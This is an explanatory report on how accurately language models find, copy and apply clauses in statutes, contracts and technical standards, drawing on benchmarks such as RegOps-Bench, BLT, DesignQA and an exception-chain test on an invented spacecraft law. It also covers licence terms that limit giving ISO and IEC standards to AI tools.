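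They also measured how well these signals separate wrong answers from right ones. For redefined familiar words, if one wrong and one right answer are picked at random, guessing that the one with more disagreement is wrong would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing from the model's stated confidence instead would be correct 46% of the time, which is no better than chance.

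Both methods detect uncertainty, and a missing definition often doesn't create any. The reporting clause is clear if "Trademarks" has its usual meaning. Repeating the question measures how much the answer varies, but every attempt uses the same incomplete text.

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports confidence scores with its answers, and these scores were more useful once the missing information was supplied. On contract questions, the same kind of comparison identified Jev's wrong answer 64% of the time without a definition and 87% of the time with a short explanation drafted from the source. Jev made different errors in the two conditions, so the improvement may not come entirely from better confidence scores.

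Checking answers with a second model catches only some errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have failed on about 29% of them.

Making a model rely more heavily on the supplied text can reduce its accuracy. Wu and Xiao tested contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's choice of words to give the supplied passages more weight. With retrieved passages alone, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, from 74.7% to 71.9% on 1,200 contract questions.

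A small model can help find risky questions in advance if the correct answers are already known. Wu and Xiao had Qwen2.5-7B read 6,529 contract questions without definitions, then ranked the questions by how little probability the model gave to the correct option. The 23% ranked riskiest accounted for about 66% of GPT-5.6 Terra's estimated errors. This ranking could save time when building a test set, but it can't flag live questions because they have no answer key.

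### Rules that point to other rules

Many regulations leave the details to other documents. A statute may create a duty, a decree may set the conditions, and an administrative notice may give the amount. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, a test of how well search systems collect all the provisions needed.

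It uses 12 Korean documents with 718 articles, in five tiers: statutes, enforcement decrees, ministerial rules, administrative notices and a practitioner's manual. Seven of them govern publicly funded research, and two cover value-added tax. The other three are decoys that use similar vocabulary but don't apply to the questions.

Of the 231 questions, 56 come from the official FAQ of a Korean research-funding agency. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated the other 175, using the FAQ as a starting point. In one question, an institution asks how large a performance bonus it can pay from leftover overhead funds. The limit is 10% of the institution's total overheads for the year if it is a university, government institute or other non-profit, and 10% of the overheads of the project concerned if it is a company.

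The user didn't say which kind of institution was asking. The article for universities doesn't state the percentage but applies the article for government institutes, so a search that found only the university article would miss the number.

Ju and Lee turned the collection into a network of articles and paragraphs, with labelled links between them. The labels distinguish these relationships:

- one provision is part of another
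- one provision cites another
- a higher rule delegates details to a lower one
- a lower rule fills in the details of a higher one
- an article defines a term
- an article requires a particular form

Fixed text patterns create the links. For example, the phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a delegation link. Because this step uses no language model, it can't hallucinate a connection, and updating the network after an amendment takes few resources. But the method depends on the law using standard phrases, as Korean regulations do.

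Their search system, RefWalk, uses the network as follows:

1. A language model reduces the question to a topic and four conditions: who is acting, when, how much is involved, and any other circumstances. "Do I need prior approval to buy a GPU for 30 million won or more?" becomes "prior approval for equipment purchase", plus the timing and the amount.
2. The software prepares three versions of the query. One is the original question, one contains only the topic and conditions, and one combines them.
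3. It runs the combined version through a search that compares meanings and collects 50 candidates.
4. Starting from up to ten of these, it follows citation and delegation links one step to other articles. Each linked article gets 70% of the score of the article that led to it.
5. A second model compares the candidates with each version of the query, which produces three rankings.
6. Each candidate keeps its best rank, and the top ten go to the answering model, which has to list its claims rule by rule.

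RefWalk scores each article as 1/(60 + rank), using its best rank across the three lists, which helps an article that matches only one version of the query. An article ranked 1st, 40th and 45th scores 1/61 and beats one ranked 5th in all three lists, which scores 1/65. Adding up the scores from all three lists, a common alternative, would reverse the order, with about 0.036 for the first article and 0.046 for the second. In the tests, this choice mattered mainly for questions that needed several articles or documents but had no special conditions. For those questions, RefWalk found 44.0% of the necessary articles using the best rank, compared with 36.2% when it added up the scores. For the other groups, adding them up was very slightly better.

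RefWalk also multiplies the score of any passage from the practitioner's manual by 0.7, so that the law itself comes first. With this formula, a manual passage that ranks first scores less than any article of law that ranks 27th or better in one of the lists, so practical instructions from the manual will probably seldom reach the top ten.

The strictest measure is how often the top ten results contained every article the question needed. The table compares RefWalk with a plain search by meaning.

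| Type of question | Questions | Average references needed | Plain search: found all | RefWalk: found all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single article, no conditions | 48 | 1.3 | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| A few articles, or a condition | 81 | 2.2 | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| Several articles or documents | 45 | 5.7 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Several facets or documents, plus a condition | 57 | 6.1 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| All | 231 | 3.7 | 38.5% | 45.9% |

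RefWalk did better than plain search in every group of questions, but it found all the necessary articles for only 6 of the 57 hardest questions, against 3 for plain search. Across all questions, it found an average of 63.8% of the necessary articles, and plain search found 55.9%. A model answering from these results will often be missing a rule it needs.

One likely reason is that RefWalk follows links only one step, while the chains in the two hardest groups average just over three. In one example, it followed a link from a decree to the notice that sets the detailed rules for joint projects with foreign partners, but missed three related articles in the same notice.

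The results may also look somewhat worse than they are, because some of the articles counted as missed may not have been necessary. Four people who work in research administration reviewed 60 of the questions. For 12 questions, at least two reviewers thought the list of necessary articles was too long. No two reviewers agreed that any list was too short.

Ju and Lee also tried 100 questions on HIPAA, the US rules on health privacy. These were far easier: RefWalk found 99% of the necessary rules, and BM25, which matches words, found 94%, compared with 34.8% on the Korean questions. Most of the HIPAA questions needed only one rule, so they didn't require following links from one rule to another.

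That result probably reflects the questions more than HIPAA itself, which has its own definitions and cross-references. A supplier that reports near-perfect retrieval may have tested its product on similar questions. Buyers can ask how many articles each test question needed and how often the system found all of them.

### Whole documents or retrieved passages

Giving the model all the text would avoid these search failures, and this is often possible. Some commercial models accept a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and the entire Korean collection is about 478,000 tokens.

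Irrelevant text can make answers worse. Ju and Lee gave Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, only the articles it needed, then repeated the test with related but unnecessary articles added to bring the total to ten. The share of its claims that matched the reference answer, with half credit for partial matches, fell from 47.5% to 40.7%. With the rule-by-rule format, the drop was smaller, from 50.0% to 47.2%.

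A whole regulation contains far more irrelevant text than that, though larger and newer models may handle it better. Ju and Lee limited the input of their open models to 32,768 tokens, about a fifteenth of the collection, so these figures don't measure how a model performs when it receives all of it.

Wu and Xiao's contract tests support a compromise. Accuracy on 1,200 questions was 82.1% with retrieved passages alone, 88.2% with the definition of every defined term that the software detected added, and 87.6% with the contract's glossary of up to 30 entries added. The extra definitions did little harm, but a glossary is short, and a hundred extra articles may do more.

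Attaching the whole text is a sensible default for one regulation of moderate length, because a missing exception is usually harder to notice than an irrelevant paragraph. A large collection has to be searched, but the prompt can always include the articles on scope, definitions and start dates, and any provision that the retrieved passages cite. For the employer's question about logs, that would mean supplying Article 26 of the AI Act together with Articles 2, 3, 6, 25, 111 and 113, Annex III and the relevant national law.

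Someone should then list every defined term in the supplied text and every reference to another provision. Any definition or referenced provision that isn't in the input is a known gap. Simple software can do much of this, and the check works even when the model is confident.

### Whether the licence allows it

Buying a technical standard doesn't necessarily include the right to give it to a model. The *Terms and conditions of sale* of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) prohibit any AI-related use of its standards without a separate licence. This covers prompting, querying, comparing, summarising and translating, among other uses. The terms apply to parts of a standard as well as the whole, so pasting one clause into a chatbot and asking what it means would need permission.

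The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s *Terms & conditions*, last updated in August 2025, are similarly broad. Customers may not put IEC publications into AI tools, "whether publicly available AI tools or privately licensed AI tools", without specific and express permission. This restriction applies even to a company account whose supplier promises not to train on the customer's data.

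Resellers can pass the restriction on to their customers. PECB, which sells standards under its own customer licence, also prohibits "vectorization" and "embedding", the steps that prepare a text for search by meaning. A company could break these terms by building a searchable index of its standards, even before anyone searches it.

ASTM International, a large US publisher of standards, sets its own licence terms. Permission from ISO or IEC doesn't cover ASTM documents, so a buyer needs to check ASTM's current licence or get written permission before uploading one.

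Paraphrasing the requirements may also breach the ISO terms. They require an additional licence for adapting a standard into internal procedures or guidance, and the AI clause covers outputs "derived from" the publication. ISO can audit customers and charge them three times the licence fee for each breach of its confidentiality rules. Uploading a standard to an outside AI company could well count as disclosing it to a third party.

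The licences also affect version control. An ISO single-user licence covers only the edition purchased, while network subscriptions include new editions published during the subscription. A single-user buyer has to check for new editions and buy them separately.

An engineer who can't supply the standard can obtain the additional licence, read the clause without the model's help, or accept the risks of a closed-book answer.

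## Finding and reading the right clause in statutes and technical standards

A model with the complete, current text in its input may still need to find a clause by its number, copy the wording, collect every other clause on the subject, tell a requirement from advice, or take a limit from a table or drawing. Models do some of these tasks much better than others.

### Finding a clause by its number

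To find a clause by its number, a model has to pick one label out of many similar ones, rather than look it up as a database would. A long statute may contain hundreds of paragraphs numbered "(2)".

*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models can find text in legal documents, using tasks that a new paralegal should get almost entirely right. The documents were witness transcripts with numbered lines, invented statutes full of nonsense words, and the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Some tasks gave the model a citation and asked for the text there, and others gave it the text and asked for the citation. In one task, a section with three short subsections defined the made-up word "roussiont" in subsection (c), but GPT-4 placed the definition in (b).

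These are the scores for GPT-4o, which they added in a 2024 revision:

| Longest input the test allowed, in tokens | US Code: wording given, find the citation | US Code: citation given, find the wording | Average of all eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 99% | 91% | 94.4% |
| 16,000 | 96% | 65% | 78.4% |
| 32,000 | 96% | 48% | 68.2% |
| 64,000 | 95% | 53% | 72.2% |
| 128,000 | 79% | 30% | 50.1% |

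Finding the citation for a given sentence was much easier than the reverse, probably because a sentence has many distinctive words to match and a citation is only a short label. Each task had 100 questions at each length, so small differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o may also have seen the questions in training, since they were already online.

In one task, which matters for anyone working with amended law, the researchers made a small change to the supplied section, such as a different number, "or" in place of "and", or "may" in place of "shall", and asked for the text. In 1,000 such questions, GPT-4 Turbo returned the old wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times and GPT-4o 10 times. Returning the wrong subsection was a more common error, but a reader is less likely to notice the old wording because it is on the right subject.

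These results are now out of date, and even at the time the weakness was easy to fix with training. After extra training on 9,900 examples, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 98% and 100% on every task at the shortest length.

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,451 questions about the 140-page rulebook for Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design and build a racing car. The questions cover extraction (reciting and listing rules), comprehension (recognising parts of the car in images) and compliance (checking a design against a rule). The best model in 2024 was GPT-4o with the whole rulebook, about 70,000 tokens, in its input.

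In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the same test with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Their system gave the model selected pages of the rulebook instead of the whole document.

| Task | Questions | Random answers | GPT-4o, whole rulebook (2024) | GPT-5-mini, best set-up (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a rule from its number | 1,192 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| List all rules on a subject | 30 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
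| Name a highlighted part | 31 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 62 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Check a drawing against a rule | 120 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Check performance data against a rule | 16 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The first three rows measure how much the answer overlaps with the expected one, and the last three give the share of correct answers. The last column slightly overstates performance because it takes the best of several set-ups for each task.

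A typical question asks the model to recite rule V.1.2, and the correct answer is "The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm". When GPT-4o answered incorrectly, it often gave a neighbouring rule (V.3.2.5 instead of V.3.2.4) or one with a similar number (F.3.2.1 instead of V.3.2.1).

Search by meaning works badly for finding a rule by its number, because the number has almost no meaning to match. With an ordinary search of this kind, GPT-4o scored 0.19 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.14. When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues instead searched images of the pages, which keep the headings and numbering, GPT-5-mini's score rose to 0.93. Adding a keyword search raised it to 0.95. Without the rulebook, GPT-5-mini scored 0.05, so it was reading the rules rather than remembering them.

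GPT-4o scored 0.61 with the page-image search, but 0.86 after the researchers trained it on about 2% of the rules. The training probably taught it the answer format, since so few examples can't have taught it the rulebook. This suggests that the lower score was partly due to how it formatted its answers.

### Copying the wording

The scoring program for recital compares the words in the answer with those in the rule, ignoring their order. The score, called F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the rule and recall is the share of the rule's words that appear in the answer. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that the model copied 95% of the rules correctly.

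The program ignores "the" and "a", which leaves eight words in rule V.1.2. An answer that gives 1425 mm instead of 1525 mm has seven of the eight right, so it scores 0.875. An answer that changes "must" to "should", or "minimum" to "maximum", gets the same score. An exact copy with a harmless "V.1.2" in front scores about 0.94. In a longer rule, one wrong number lowers the score even less. The average score can therefore be high even when answers contain the errors that matter most in compliance work.

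Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, used a stricter test in which a single wrong character counts as a failure. The test includes clauses from contracts filed with the US securities regulator. The small open models they tested made two main kinds of error. They substituted a plausible word in the middle of a passage, or they kept copying past its end. In a contract, copying too far could make a condition from the next clause look like part of the requested one.

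Their remedy is an add-on called CopyGen, which steers the model while it writes:

1. It compares the latest words of the output with the source to see whether the model is copying.
2. If so, it estimates how much further the passage runs and proposes that text.
3. It checks the proposal token by token against the model's own preferences, with a small learned correction, and keeps only the part before the first doubtful token.

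This raised the share of exact copies by about 35% compared with the same models without it. Larger models probably copy better to begin with. It is simpler to have the model give only the clause number and have ordinary software insert the text from the file. The inserted text will then match the file exactly, though the model may still give the wrong number.

Quotation is also safer than paraphrase. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) covers about 131,000 sentences that people had checked for errors. It reports errors in 1.9% of the sentences that models had copied from their sources and 12.2% of those the models had written themselves. Some of the gap may arise because models copy when the answer is easy to find. A perfectly copied sentence can still come from the wrong clause.

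Merging several answers to the same question doesn't necessarily help. When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times and had a second model call merge the answers, the recital score fell from 0.93 to 0.71. Some products may be unable to quote at all. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on recital in 2024 because a built-in filter stopped it from repeating its input.

### Listing every clause on a subject

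Listing all the relevant rules is much harder, with scores of 0.42 and 0.56. One question asks for all the rules relevant to suspension, and the answer is a long list from several chapters. When asked about aerodynamics, GPT-4o left out three rules that contain the word "aerodynamic" and three more that the aerodynamics rules refer to.

The scores understate the models' ability somewhat. Doris and colleagues built the answer key by searching for the term, then adding the sub-rules of each match and any other rules mentioned there. A rule that concerns suspension without using the word would count as a wrong answer. Models also lose marks for listing F.11.2.1.a, b and c where the key has only F.11.2.1. But GPT-4o did miss rules on aerodynamics, and a word search would have found the three direct matches.

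Running GPT-5-mini five times and merging the lists scored 0.56, the same as running it once, and used nearly 100,000 tokens per question. It makes more sense to have software list every occurrence of the term and its synonyms, and then have the model look for clauses that cover the subject in other words, though someone still has to follow the cross-references.

Searching for "shall" to list obligations misses some of them and also returns passages that aren't obligations. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) draws on earlier research to explain the misses. Obligations often sit inside conditions and exceptions that simple patterns don't catch, and a clause can imply a requirement for a software system without any verb of obligation.

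*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) gives an example of the opposite problem from rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A program extracted obligations and a language model verified them. In a check of 66 obligations from a rule on renewable fuel, three were wrong, all because the system had read sentences beginning "EPA may publish" as duties of the companies, when they give the agency a choice. To avoid this error, a reader has to identify the subject of the sentence as well as the meaning of the verb. The check didn't measure how many obligations the system missed.

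### The strength of the verb

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, fix the meanings of "shall", "should", "may" and "can" in ISO and IEC standards. The examples here are invented.

| Verb | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement: a product that doesn't do this fails the standard | The guard shall withstand a force of 500 N |
| should | Recommendation: another choice still complies | The guard should be yellow |
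| may | Permission | The guard may have a window |
| can | Possibility or capability, with no rule attached | Sunlight can weaken the guard |

In these standards, "must" marks a constraint from outside the document, such as a law, while "shall" marks the document's own requirements. Many other documents, including the Formula SAE rulebook, use "must" for their own requirements. US regulations use "may not" for a prohibition, although in everyday English it often means only that something might not happen. A model therefore needs the convention of the particular document, which is another reason to supply its introductory clauses.

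People generally agree about these categories. For *ComplianceNLP* (2026), annotators sorted sentences of financial regulation into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and recommendations. Their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed less, at 0.78, on which provision a cross-reference referred to.

The risk is greater when a model restates a rule in its own words. In everyday English, "should" expresses a weaker obligation than "must", but in an ISO standard it creates no obligation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) compared "must", "have to", "ought to" and "should", and found that "should" ranked third in force for both people and language models. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-generated text uses fewer words of obligation than human writing does. That finding concerns writing in general, not summaries of rules, but it suggests that a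 paraphrase is more likely to soften a duty than to strengthen it.

Suppose a model summarises rule V.1.2 as "the wheelbase should be at least 1525 mm". The team wants a car that turns tightly, so it treats the figure as advice and builds one with a wheelbase of 1490 mm. The car breaks the rule, and inspectors can keep it off the track. Lengthening the wheelbase at that point means rebuilding the suspension or the frame. Treating a recommendation as a requirement is usually safer but can still waste money, for example if a manufacturer pays for a test that the standard only recommends.

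### Normative and informative text

The effect of a verb such as "shall" also depends on where it appears in a standard. The normative parts set out what users have to follow, and the informative parts help them understand it. Each annex is labelled as normative or informative. A normative annex is as binding as the main clauses, even if it is at the back of the document. An informative annex can describe an optional test method using "shall" repeatedly. Those instructions bind anyone who chooses the method, but nobody has to choose it to comply with the standard.

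A normative part of a standard can contain sentences that aren't requirements. A "should" there is still a recommendation, and notes and examples are informative. Standards divide the documents they cite in the same way, listing those needed for their requirements as normative references and putting background reading in the bibliography.

A passage copied out of an annex can lose the label that marks the annex as informative or normative. If a model receives "The sample shall rest for 24 hours" without the heading "Annex C (informative)", nothing in the extract shows that the test is optional. Whoever prepares the text should keep the annex heading with every extract, and quotations in the answer should include it too.

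### Reviewing a whole standard

*Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed recent test of these distinctions. The researchers inserted 7,306 drafting errors into 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 per document, and asked 14 models to review the complete documents. The errors were of 25 types in five categories.

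| Category | Error types | Example | Errors found by GPT-5.5 | Best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 6 | An annex has no normative or informative label | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| Scope | 3 | The text covers products outside the stated scope | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Normative wording | 7 | "Should" replaces "shall" | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Terminology | 5 | Two sections use different terms for one concept | 19.1% | 26.0% |
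| Normative references | 4 | The list includes a standard mentioned only in a note | 43.9% | 60.4% |

The seven types of error in normative wording are:

- "should" where the standard needs "shall"
- "shall" where it needs "should"
- "may" where it needs "shall"
- "must" mixed with "shall"
- vague phrases such as "as far as possible"
- "should not" where it needs "shall not"
- a verb that doesn't fit the content, such as "may" in a mandatory safety rule

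Across all categories, GPT-5.6-sol found 52.0% of the errors, the highest share of any model. Human reviewers found 83.1% on a separate sample of documents. GPT-5.5 found 50.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol's lead over it is uncertain. The detailed percentages for GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 are consistent with a sample of 46 documents rather than 488.

The main score, CMCS, was 0.328 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.664 for the humans. It multiplies the share of errors found by a penalty for those missed, so a reviewer who finds half the errors in a document scores about 0.30 even with no false alarms. A hundred false alarms in one document would lower that document's score by only 7.5%, so CMCS is a poor guide to how much time a person would waste on wrong suggestions.

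GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% on normative wording, which tests whether a model can tell which verb the drafter ought to have used. When "should" replaces "shall", the reviewer has to infer from the context that the drafter meant a requirement, which is much harder than reporting the verb on the page. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 misreads most verbs. The standards are in Chinese, so the models were judging the Chinese counterparts of these verbs.

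The marking is also strict, since an answer counts only if it names the right section, category and error type. Some types overlap, so a safety rule weakened to "should" could reasonably fall under either the first or last type in the list. Models found the right section more often than they named the right error, so the percentages may understate how useful the models are to a human reviewer.

Wang and colleagues found more errors by dividing the work. Their system reviews the document once for everything, then again for each category and for the riskiest error types. It also uses fixed rules to scan for verbs, numbering and references. The system raised the share of errors that GPT-5.5 found from 50.5% to 73.1%. Without the general review, the CMCS fell from 0.509 to about 0.22, lower than with a single prompt, which suggests that the specialised checks need an overview of the document.

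### Tables and drawings

To read a limit from a table, a model has to match the right row and column, then apply the unit and any footnote. Software that extracts text from a PDF can lose the rows and columns. A table of wall thicknesses for three materials might become "Steel aluminium titanium 2.0 3.0 1.2 mm", and in a larger table the extracted text may not show which number belongs to which material. Footnotes need particular care in ISO and IEC standards because table footnotes, unlike ordinary notes, can contain requirements.

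Neither Doris and colleagues nor Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report a separate score for tables, but their examples show how reading them can go wrong. In one compliance question, GPT-4o compared a chart of the body sizes a car had to fit with a chart of the sizes it did fit. It declared the car compliant after finding that the heights matched, but the weights, in another row, broke the rule. This was its only mistake on the 16 performance questions, but with so few questions, each answer changes the score by about six percentage points.

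The drawing questions show part of the car with its dimensions and ask whether it complies with a rule. Two-thirds of the drawings comply, so answering "yes" every time would score 67%. That is a better baseline for GPT-4o's 83% than the 50% for random answers. When GPT-4o received passages from a text search, it scored 68%, hardly better than always answering "yes".

Five of the model's mistakes with the whole rulebook came from working out lengths with a scale bar, and two came from using one dimension where the answer needed the sum or difference of two. In two others, it misidentified the parts that a dimension connected. It also once misread 0.9 as 9, an error that reading the rule more carefully would not correct.

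Two years later, GPT-5-mini did no better on drawings, scoring 82%. In its best set-up, the model described four enlarged, overlapping quarters of each image, then answered from the descriptions and the original image. Most of the gain over the basic set-up came from letting the model reason for longer, which alone raised the score from 77% to 80%. Another method cut the drawings into separate parts, and accuracy fell to 43%, or 53% with written descriptions added, so enlargements are useful only alongside the whole drawing.

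Models are also weak at recognising parts. Shown separate images of a steering wheel, a steering column and a steering rack, GPT-4o called two of them an "impact attenuator" (a crash absorber) and the third a "front hoop". If a model misidentifies the part, it will check the wrong measurement even when it has found the correct limit.

### Which steps to rely on

AI models can now find and copy a numbered clause from a document of moderate length reliably enough for routine use, provided someone checks the result against the source. A small model already does both well when given the right pages, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably better. There is less evidence for very long inputs.

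Current models can probably also report the verb in a quoted sentence correctly, though none of these studies measured that directly. The quotation should stay in the final document, next to any paraphrase. It is easy to tell whether a clause is normative if its heading is included.

A model's list of relevant clauses is a starting point and doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Models are also unreliable at checking a whole standard for wrong verbs or inconsistent terms. An engineer should personally read any limit in a complex table or measurement from a drawing, including its unit and footnotes, before comparing it with the design.

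## Applying conditions and exceptions: by the model or by a program

After finding the right clause, a reader still has to apply it to the facts by checking each condition and combining the results. Conditions joined by "and" must all hold, while only one of those joined by "or" has to. "Unless" introduces an exception, which may have exceptions of its own. A language model can do all of this itself and give a verdict on whether the case complies, or it can help write the rule as a program that works out the verdict.

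### An exception chain worked by hand

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Its flight-readiness requirement has four parts:

- Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- People with at least 1,000 flight hours are exempt, whatever their age or mission.

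For example, a 62-year-old with 700 hours and no licence applies for an orbital mission. Without a licence, she fails the basic rule. Her age would exempt her, but that exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions, and she has too few hours for the last exemption. She therefore doesn't meet the requirement. On a suborbital mission she would, because the age exemption would apply.

The chain reduces to three ways to meet the requirement. If A is having 500 hours and a licence, B is being 60 or over, C is an orbital mission and D is having 1,000 hours, a person meets the requirement when A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D is true. Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

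| Case | 500 hours and licence | 60 or over, not orbital | 1,000 hours | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 62, 700 hours, no licence, orbital | No | No | No | No |
| Age 62, 700 hours, no licence, suborbital | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last two cases come from the test itself. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected both applicants in all three attempts. The 60-year-old doesn't need an exemption, since he has a licence and almost twice the required hours. The model may have treated losing the age exemption as failing the whole requirement.

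### Earlier programs and tests

Rules in this form look much like computer code. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a program. Simpson and colleagues treat that project as the predecessor of their own. The program was written in Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof of the answer. It handled exceptions through "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false if the computer can't prove it. This works well for "unless", but a fact nobody entered also counts as false.

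In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced SARA, a test with nine simplified sections of US federal tax law and 376 short cases about imaginary taxpayers. In 276 cases the question is whether a statement about the law and the case is true, and in the other 100 it is how much tax the taxpayer owes. Their Prolog program answers every case correctly, but they translated both the law and the facts of each case by hand, so the perfect score shows only that these rules can be written as code. They also warned that small encoding mistakes can cause catastrophic failures.

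Language models of that time did badly on SARA. Even in 2023, *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* left out the 100 tax calculations because GPT-3 handled large numbers so poorly.

By late 2024, models could take in much longer rules. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) put up to 20,000 tokens of rules in the prompt and set 816 problems on airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and US income tax. On the hardest baggage problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, given a worked example, applied 93% of the necessary rules. Of the rules it applied, it got 96% right. Yet only 46% of its final totals were correct, because a single mistake in a long calculation makes the total wrong. GPT-4o got 5% of the totals right, though these scores are now out of date.

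### Frontier models and nested exceptions

Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in their results. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the rule engine they compare with the models and is piloting it with UK immigration solicitors. They have published their cases, prompts and test software, so others can repeat the work.

Their main benchmark has 225 cases in four sets. Two sets cover real UK citizenship requirements, one uses the spacecraft law, and one uses an invented insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. Each model received the full rules and a list of facts, such as the applicant's age, and had to say whether the person or claim qualified. The prompt gave no special advice about exceptions. Most models answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

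The engine's score of 100% on this benchmark means little, because the answer key comes from the same encoded rules that the engine runs. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on the citizenship cases, where an applicant can qualify by any of several routes, but nested exceptions led to more errors.

| Model | Spacecraft, March (of 68) | Spacecraft, April (of 68) | Insurance, March (of 58) | Insurance, April (of 74) |
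|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | Not tested | 56 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 | Not tested | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 | Not tested | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 | Not tested | 72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 46 | 65 |

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected an eligible applicant in seven spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues reran each case ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 attempts, so its true success rate on these cases is unlikely to be above about 4%. As in Wu and Xiao's tests, a majority vote can't correct an error that a model makes every time.

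Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 of the 68 cases to exploit weaknesses they had already seen in models, so seven errors in 68 is not an ordinary error rate.

They then tried to fix the problem with a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. False rejections fell from seven to four, but false approvals rose from zero to 20, and correct answers fell from 61 to 44. The model now approved applicants with 499 hours, people with expired medical certificates, and older applicants for orbital missions who had lost their age exemption.

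Checking only the seven known failures would have made the new prompt look like an improvement. The result comes from one prompt, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work. Simpson and colleagues announced tests of three other prompts, including one that evaluates each route separately before combining them, but hadn't run the tests by July 2026.

### Silent drift

By April, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, although its name hadn't changed and its developer, Anthropic, had announced no new version. This kind of change in behaviour is called silent drift. It doesn't always improve results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct answers to 60, although a difference that small could be chance.

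Opus 4.6 now passed at least six of the seven cases it had previously failed on every attempt. Chance can't explain that change, but a difference in the test set-up might. Simpson and colleagues report that they used the same prompt and test software, but they had made mistakes with that software before. They had raised one GPT-5.3 score from 27% to 64% after finding that the software cut answers off, and withdrew another result because they couldn't reproduce it.

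Whatever the cause, a company that approved or rejected this model in March would have been relying on outdated results within weeks. GPT-5.3 couldn't be retested because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Test results therefore need a date as well as a model name, and rerunning a fixed set of cases shows whether performance has changed.

The insurance policy has a long chain of exceptions. It never covers repairs to the defective part itself. It covers other property that the failure damages, but not property that builders damage to reach the defect. For projects worth at least £100 million, it also covers this access damage, unless the defect is in the design. For projects worth at least £500 million, it covers access damage even when the defect is in the design. In March, GPT-5.4 correctly accepted a claim on an £800 million project but wrongly rejected the same claim at exactly £500 million. In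 April, it got both right.

With most of the old failures gone, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at a low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it answered immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. The three set-ups that made mistakes all failed the same case, a claim for access damage on a £200 million project. They approved the claim because the project was large enough, but according to the answer key it should have been rejected, because the damage first had to qualify under an earlier clause.

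The answer key could be the problem here. The lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no construction-insurance professional had checked them. When three out of four set-ups give a different answer from an unchecked key, the dispute may be about what the policy means, and correct logic can't settle that.

### Letting a program apply the rule

The alternative is to encode the rule once and have ordinary software apply it to every case. In the system that Simpson and colleagues describe, this works as follows:

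1. A language model reads the source and drafts the rules as code, citing the clause behind each one. Software checks that the citations lead to real passages.
2. Experts write test cases with the correct outcomes, including rare combinations of exceptions.
3. The software runs the draft on these cases, and the model revises it until it passes.
4. The system converts the approved rules into logical formulas and stores them as a fixed version.
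5. For each new case, a person or a model fills in the facts, such as "age: 59" and "flight hours: 1,000".
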